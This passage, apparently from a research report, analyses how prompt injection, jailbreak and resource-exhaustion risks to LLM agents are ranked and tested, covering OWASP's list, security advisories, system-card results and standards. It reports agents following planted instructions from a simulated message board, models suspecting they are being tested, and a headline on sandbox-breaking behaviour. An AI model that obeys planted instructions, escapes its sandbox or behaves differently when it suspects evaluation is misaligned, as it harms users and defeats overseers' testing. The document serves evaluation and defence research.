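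### How OWASP ranks the risks

The OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open community of security specialists, publishes a list of the ten most critical risks for applications built on LLMs. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the latest edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, released in August, the project gathered the views of hundreds of experts and compared them with thousands of real incidents (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

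According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* by the security company Invicti (2026), the practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of OWASP's ranking and the incidents for one quarter. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to assign a category. The project's leaders gave the incidents less weight so that one unusual year couldn't override the vote.

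The vote and the incidents disagree sharply about prompt injection. Practitioners voted it the top risk, but the incident data alone would have dropped it from the top ten. Sensitive information disclosure is in second place, and Invicti describes it as the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. If it came second in both, a simple weighted average of the ranks would have put it ahead of prompt injection, even if prompt injection was as high as eleventh in the data:

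$$0.75\times 2+0.25\times 2=2 \quad<\quad 0.75\times 1+0.25\times 11=3.5$$

The project must have either combined something other than ranks, such as vote scores in which prompt injection had a large lead, or made an exception.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": companies work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach public databases. This may be true, but neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs reports a test of it. The explanation also makes the top ranking hard to challenge with data, because a high count would have supported the ranking too. The count may also be low because companies fix injections in their own products without telling anyone, or because databases list an injection under its result, such as a data leak.

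Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. A model can confidently give a wrong answer without being attacked, so the incident ranking mixes accidents with attacks.

### One hundred security advisories

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied flaws in published software. They found 295 GitHub security advisories, dated January 2025 to January 2026, that refer to LLM-related components. They excluded packages that had little to do with LLMs, drew a random sample of 100 advisories from the rest, and labelled each with one or more of OWASP's 2025 categories. Those categories closely match the 2026 list, except that some changed in scope and "system prompt leakage" became "hidden context exposure".

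The table follows the 2026 ranking. The matches with attack targets are approximate, since OWASP's list also includes causes, design faults and accidents.

| OWASP risk, 2026 order | Advisories out of 100 | Closest attack target | Tested by the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 18 | Any target | Yes |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | Information exfiltration | Mainly through planted text |
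| 3. Excessive agency | 20 | Tool hijacking | Harmful actions, but not needless permissions |
| 4. Supply chain | 44 | None | No |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | 7 | None | No |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | 17 | Service disruption | No |
| 7. Misinformation | 0 | None | No |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | 0 | Information exfiltration | No |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | Information exfiltration | No |
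| 10. Improper output handling | 12 | None | No |

Safety bypass, the only target of four of the six benchmarks, has no entry of its own. At most it forms part of prompt injection, which the 2025 edition defines broadly enough to include jailbreaks. Advisories could hardly record it anyway, because they describe faults in software packages, and a chatbot that writes a phishing email doesn't reveal such a fault. Neither does one company's chatbot that reveals its hidden instructions. The zero for hidden context exposure therefore doesn't show that such leaks are rare. Shifat and colleagues suggest that reporting practices may explain it.

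Prompt injection usually appears with another fault. Of the 18 advisories, 13 also have the label for excessive agency, improper output handling or both. In one, a hostile prompt influences what the model sends to a tool, and the software runs that output as a command without checking it. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident only one label, many such cases could have been filed under other headings.

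Many of the other advisories concern faults that no set of prompts could reveal. Supply chain, the largest category, covers weaknesses, such as a missing login check, in the packages and services an application depends on. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of programming error specific to LLMs.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines only flaws in which the model plays a part, and finds that injection and execution weaknesses account for 65.9% of them. These weaknesses are programming errors that let an attacker insert code or commands, so the figure is not the share of prompt injections.

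The 17 advisories for unbounded consumption show that software around LLMs can run out of resources, but they aren't evidence that attackers plant decoy reasoning problems. The weakness most often paired with this label was a missing limit on how much memory or other resources a program may use. For 17 advisories out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 26%, so the order of the categories with 17 to 20 advisories could be due to chance.

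### Overspending without an attacker

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, drawn from public reports on 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days because of a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The paper also includes 47 related reports, such as requests for a spending limit that the software lacked. Among all 110 reports, the most common cause was a retry loop, in which an agent repeats a failed step and each attempt costs money.

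These cases are accidents, which Khan attributes to software faults and missing controls. They show that ordinary agents can spend money without an effective limit, and an attacker who could trigger the same loop would cause the same loss. The catalogue doesn't show that anyone attacks agents this way.

Zhang and colleagues, who built DoW-Bench, cite a project called AgentDoS that searched 20 open-source agents for ways to exhaust their resources and found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of them. Zhang's team also scanned 3,830 public repositories of software that connects agents to tools, and only 71 (1.9%) had any visible safeguard against runaway costs. Protection may be more common than this figure suggests, since the researchers argue that the controls belong in the program running the agent, not in the tool software they scanned.

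Khan makes no claim about how often agents overspend. He chose projects that offered a budget setting or already had a report of overspending, then searched them for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". To check whether this choice had produced the pattern, he examined 20 popular projects without filtering for budget problems and found qualifying reports in 12. One person judged all those reports, often from only a title and first comment.

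The catalogue has 25 reports from 2024 and 52 from 2025. Khan doesn't interpret the increase as a rise in risk, because the number of agent projects and users also grew. Closed products such as the code editor Cursor don't appear in the catalogue.

### Why the counts disagree

About one in 1,200 of the web injections tries to obtain secrets, but information disclosure appears in 17 of the 100 advisories and seems to rank second in OWASP's incident data. These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. The web study covers text on public pages, the advisories cover faults in open-source packages, and OWASP's data also include harm that no attacker caused.

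None of these sources measures how often people attempt each kind of attack. An injection on a page that no agent visits is counted the same as one on a busy page, and an advisory is counted once whether nobody or a thousand people exploited the flaw. So an operator can't use these counts as the deployment weights needed to correct a benchmark average.

Some attacks are also much easier to notice than others. A company will probably investigate if its agent publishes private code, but it may not trace a larger bill to planted text. Researchers also have more reason to write up a new trick against a famous product than another ordinary injection, so published demonstrations probably overrepresent unusual attacks, while a search for stock phrases overrepresents ordinary ones.

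Records of attacks on deployed systems are good evidence that an attack is possible. One documented case of a planted instruction surviving in Copilot's memory is enough reason to test other assistants with memory for the same weakness, even if the attack is rare. But the absence of a kind of attack from the records is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

The gap between research and practice was a concern before agents became common. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about their use of AI and compared the answers with the threat models of the six most studied attacks on AI. All the threat models applied to some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely have in practice. The survey covered AI in general, so it doesn't show which LLM attacks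 deserve a benchmark. The six product attacks don't require such information, because each works through text that the attacker puts where the agent will read it.

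## What developers and standards bodies claim from these tests

A developer that releases a major language model usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and their results. The robustness section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses none of the six benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues audited. It relies on private tests and on attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise describes mostly in-house testing. If system cards relied on AdvBench or HarmBench, every gap in those benchmarks would carry over into the developer's safety claims. The tests they do use are more demanding than the public benchmarks, but they still concentrate on jailbreaks and planted instructions.

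### How developers attack their own models

| Test | What the attacker wants | Where the attacks come from | Does the attacker adapt? | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreaks | Help with biological, violent or cyber harm | Private; language models wrote them to beat earlier GPT models | No | Astra refuses more often than its predecessors |
| OpenAI, conversations | Harmful help over several turns | Private; based on internal red-teaming exercises | Yes | Astra improves on earlier models |
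| OpenAI, automated injections | To override the agent's instructions, as its user or through planted text | Private; GPT-Red, an automated attacker | Automated attacks | Astra is OpenAI's most robust model to prompt injection |
| Gray Swan, for OpenAI | Data theft, data destruction, system compromise or payments, through planted text | 1,810 attacks from competitions in early 2026 | No | Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol |
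| Anthropic, injections against Opus 5 | To redirect agents that write code, use a computer or browse the web | In-house and outside testers | Yes, in the tests of each setting | Opus 5 is much more robust than Opus 4.8 |

The fixed jailbreak test makes OpenAI's older models look worse than a neutral test would, because the attackers were told to get past earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on a random 10% of prompts. On a test of only the prompts that beat the older model, the older model would refuse 0% and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that this selection lowers the older models' scores. In a separate post on Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that refusals in its cyber jailbreak tests rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. If it chose those prompts in the same way, part of the increase comes from the selection.

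OpenAI also guarded against training to the test by taking half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that it didn't use to generate training data.

The conversation test is stronger evidence because the attacker can read each answer and change its approach. OpenAI also scores this test by the worst case, so the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attempts. It plots the results against *n* to show how much extra attempts help the attacker. None of the six public benchmarks tests jailbreaks this way. Anthropic has since argued for more testing of this sort. In a 13 November paper, described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, it warned that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use.

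### Two success rates for the same model

Astra's results differ widely between OpenAI's own injection test and Gray Swan's. In OpenAI's test of planted instructions, the defender's success rate was 99.79%, up from 96.23%, so attacks succeeded on 0.21% of queries. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate was 8.5%, about 40 times as high.

Much of the difference comes from how the two tests count. OpenAI averages over all queries, while Gray Swan estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeds. If the attempts are independent, an 8.5% chance of that requires an average success rate per attempt of at least

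$$1-(1-0.085)^{1/15}\approx 0.59\%$$

This is still nearly three times OpenAI's figure, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder for Astra to resist. One possible reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also uses in the internal test. An operator should give the outside result more weight, although Gray Swan collected its attacks before Astra's release and so didn't adapt them to Astra.

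An agent's setting can matter even more. VentureBeat describes system card results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, separated by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that used the model in only one of these settings could not have judged its risk from an average of the two.

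Developers' figures are also hard to compare because some tests include safeguards and others don't. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that screen conversations in its products. Anthropic includes safeguards in its Opus 5 results unless it specifies otherwise. For the later Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic ran the agent safety tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

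Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Approved organisations can use Mythos without the same restrictions, so a jailbreak result for Fable can't support a claim about Mythos.

Anthropic also claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's and that they blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both claims can be true if the older classifiers often blocked harmless requests. But the drop in blocked requests is evidence only that the model is more convenient to use, so the robustness claim needs separate attack tests.

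### An outside test across several developers

Gray Swan has tested models from several companies, which makes up for some of the differences between system cards. The table combines figures from OpenAI, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report on Gray Swan's public tracker.

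| Model | Developer | Chance of a successful injection in 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | UA.News |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% | UA.News |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | UA.News |

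The three sources may have used different editions of the test, so the order of the models near the top means little. The gap between Nvidia's model and the leaders is far too large to attribute to different editions. Nvidia releases Nemotron's weights, and open models generally did worse on the tracker than closed ones. The test also doesn't cover users who download an open model's weights and retrain it to obey.

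All of these figures concern planted instructions, so they provide no evidence on whether Gemini resists jailbreaks or whether Opus 5 can keep one customer's records private from another. According to Business Standard, Google assesses content safety and advanced capabilities separately, and combines automated tests with manual attacks by specialist teams.

### Gaps that private testing fills

Private tests cover some attacks that the widely used public benchmarks leave out. Examples include OpenAI's conversations and its test of messages between agents. OpenAI developed the message test after its agents communicated with one another during an attack on the company Hugging Face. In the test, an agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board that already contains instructions to reveal private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84%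 of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would follow such instructions in normal use.

This test is close to an injection from another agent, a class for which the only public benchmarks are specialist ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the test doesn't measure communication between agents that work for the same user in the same coding program.

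These tests still largely omit attacks meant to disrupt a service. OpenAI's robustness section has no test of an attacker who tries to slow the service or run up its costs, and Anthropic's Opus 5 card has no section on such attacks. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports a "service disruption" figure from simulated workplaces, where it checks whether an agent causes harm by itself when instructions are ambiguous or permissions are complicated. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, and in 0.3% with one. Nobody in the simulations is trying to cause a disruption, so the result isn't evidence that Astra resists deliberate attempts.

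OpenAI could still reuse this work. The simulated workplaces already include email, messaging and project management, and OpenAI has a way to recognise a disrupted service. It could plant instructions in those workplaces that aim to disrupt the service, but it would need further measures to detect an attack that only increases costs.

Gray Swan's tracker comes closest to being an exception. One of its 17 indicators is excessive token generation, according to UA.News. This is relevant to running costs, but a model can write too much without any attacker, so the indicator tests service disruption only if somebody causes the excess on purpose. Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and keeps control of their conclusions. It has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, one of the companies it assesses, although Nvidia's poor result doesn't suggest favourable treatment.

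It is unclear how well these tests cover the extraction of hidden prompts and private data. OpenAI tests whether users can override a developer's instructions, and these tests may include attempts to reveal those instructions. Astra resisted 99.99% of these attacks, but the result isn't broken down by whether the attacker was trying to obtain a secret or change the agent's task. Gray Swan's attacks include data theft, but only through planted text.

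### Where the wording is broader than the evidence

Most of the developers' specific claims stay within their evidence. Anthropic finds Opus 5.5 similar to or better than Opus 5 "on every prompt injection evaluation we report", so the claim covers only tests that Anthropic ran and published. Anthropic also writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is weaker than a claim that none exists.

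The Opus 5.5 summary also reports bad results that a single robustness score could have hidden. In conversations, the model became safer on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance and influence operations. Among the models tested as agents, it refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI's summary is less precise. One headline claim is that "GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessors." The next sentence limits this to jailbreaks, and a later point adds prompt injection, but a reader who remembers only the headline could take it to include attacks on availability or on private data. OpenAI also says Astra is its most robust model to prompt injection, but this claim is broader than the tests behind it because it doesn't specify which forms of injection OpenAI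 tried.

OpenAI is more careful in its section on alignment, which concerns whether the model itself respects limits. Six days after publishing the card, it expanded that section's limitations to state that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. This is equally true of the robustness tests. The robustness section includes a useful warning that it measures only one layer of protection, but no similar warning about untested kinds of attack.

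Maple and colleagues also claim more than their evidence supports in one place. In the summary of the MLCommons benchmark, they describe a resilient system as one that seldom produces forbidden content "even in response to emerging jailbreaks." In the next sentence, they explain that the benchmark tests known classes of jailbreak and doesn't develop new ones. A system that does well on the benchmark could therefore still fail against an emerging jailbreak.

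The Decoder made the strongest claim, saying in a headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based injection. Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against the model as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent and representative, that result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result is impressive, but "solved" also implies that attackers won't find another method.

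None of these documents claims that a model is safe from every attack. The usual problem is that they present a claim about some jailbreaks or injections as a claim about "robustness", without listing what the tests leave out.

### What law and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Companies can use the accompanying Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply. Under the Code, evaluations should have internal and external validity, so a company that signs it has to consider whether its results apply outside the test. Safety measures should also withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning.

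Neither text prescribes a list of attack techniques or requires a statement of what the tests cover. The Code organises testing mainly by potential harm. Signatories must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. An attack that runs up a customer's computing bill doesn't clearly fall under any of these, so a company could follow the Code conscientiously and never test for it.

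Anthropic describes how it meets these duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers California's law on frontier AI. A gap in one of its system cards therefore doesn't prove that the company has broken either set of rules.

The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is closer to a shared classification. It sorts attacks on generative models by whether the attacker wants to break availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. These goals are similar to the four targets that Iyer and colleagues use. But the taxonomy provides voluntary terminology and doesn't require developers to test attacks with each goal.

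MLCommons can't compel anyone either, but its benchmark is a good example of how to state scope. Besides listing what they exclude, Maple and colleagues specify that their attacker controls only the prompt and can't see the model's weights, hidden instructions or internal workings. They claim to cover the categories in their taxonomy, but not every variant within them. They also recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, so that a useless system isn't mistaken for a safe one.

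### A shared grid and a statement of coverage

Mapping every benchmark onto one grid would be an easy first step because it mostly requires reading documentation, but everyone would have to accept the same categories. The audit's coverage figure ranged from 17% to 81% depending on the counting method, so a required percentage would give developers a reason to argue for the most flattering one. They might also add one weak test to each empty cell. Publishing the filled and empty cells, with the tests behind each filled one, would be better than publishing a percentage.

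Chang and colleagues propose something similar for defences against prompt injection. Developers would state which categories of attack a defence covers, what assumptions it relies on and how much it impairs the agent's ordinary work. Operators would use the same terms to list the attacks their product faces.

For example, a company selling a defence for email assistants might state that it tested the product against readable instructions from untrusted senders, with and without conditions, but not against instructions that change the assistant's memory. An operator whose assistant remembers past conversations would then know that it needed another defence or another test, which it couldn't have learned from a claim that the product "resists prompt injection".

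Such statements need precise definitions, because several of the nine distinctions depend on the system or the reader. Chang and colleagues count an instruction as hidden only in relation to a particular view of the page. Whether it is readable depends on the reviewer's languages and technical knowledge. A reviewer in Warsaw can read an instruction in Polish, but one in Madrid might need a translation. Unless developers state whose view and knowledge they assumed, two of them could report the same coverage after running quite different tests.

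A list of tested categories also doesn't show how much effort went into attacking each one, since a developer could list a category after a single failed attempt. The statement should therefore include the number of attempts, whether the attacker adapted to the defence, and which safeguards were switched on. Developers already know this, so including it would take little extra work.

### The cost of results by category

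Separate results for each category would let operators weight them for their own products, but they require many more tests than an average does. To establish with 95% confidence that attackers succeed less than 1% of the time, a developer needs 299 independent attempts with no successes. Testing all 24 cells of the audit's grid this way would take 7,176 attempts. Testing the 144 pairwise combinations of injection properties would take 43,056 if each attempt counted for only one combination. One attack can cover several combinations, which reduces the number, but then the developer can't tell from a success which combination was responsible.

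The attempts may take little work if a program can generate and score them. Setting up the environments takes more, such as a shared server under load or an agent whose memory lasts between sessions. It would make sense for developers to start with the cells that matter to their products and mark the others as untested.

Results by category can also help attackers. The Opus 4.6 figures showed that planting instructions worked much better in a graphical interface than in a restricted coding environment. But attackers could have learned this by trying both, and without the figures a customer choosing where to deploy an agent would have had to run the same tests. Publishing results for broad categories seems to help customers more than attackers. Publishing the wording of successful attacks shifts the balance toward attackers, because they can copy it.

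Maple and colleagues publish results by category and hazard but withhold the prompts, reusable templates, code and detailed settings. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can ask to examine the evidence under controlled conditions.

### Private tests that change over time

If a benchmark keeps its prompts secret, as the MLCommons one does, replacing them regularly limits the damage from leaks. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts are varied or whether the judge scored the answers correctly. Many of the criticisms of AdvBench and HarmBench were possible only because those benchmarks are public.

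A benchmark can be partly public. AILuminate, the MLCommons test of ordinary safety that provides the jailbreak benchmark's baseline, has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, divided between a public practice set and a private official set. Researchers can search the practice set for bad questions and missing topics, while the official score depends on prompts that developers haven't seen. This works only if the two sets are similar, which an auditor would again have to check.

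Another option is to publish each private set after replacing it. That would allow delayed scrutiny, but old attacks may still work on older products and on open-weight models, whose developers can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

Replacing tests also breaks comparisons over time. OpenAI reasonably dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. It therefore reports results for earlier models on its current tests, and warns against comparing those results with scores in older system cards. It also checks new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, to catch old weaknesses that return.

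Independent testers reduce reliance on a developer's word. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security. Their work helps check coverage only if they can choose which attacks to try, or at least publish which ones the developer asked them to leave out.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, even when the test is secret and varied. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic therefore also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and research on the models' internal workings. In tests of new classes of attack, a crude simulated office or server could make models more suspicious, so developers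 would need to report how often the model suspected a test alongside how often the attack succeeded.
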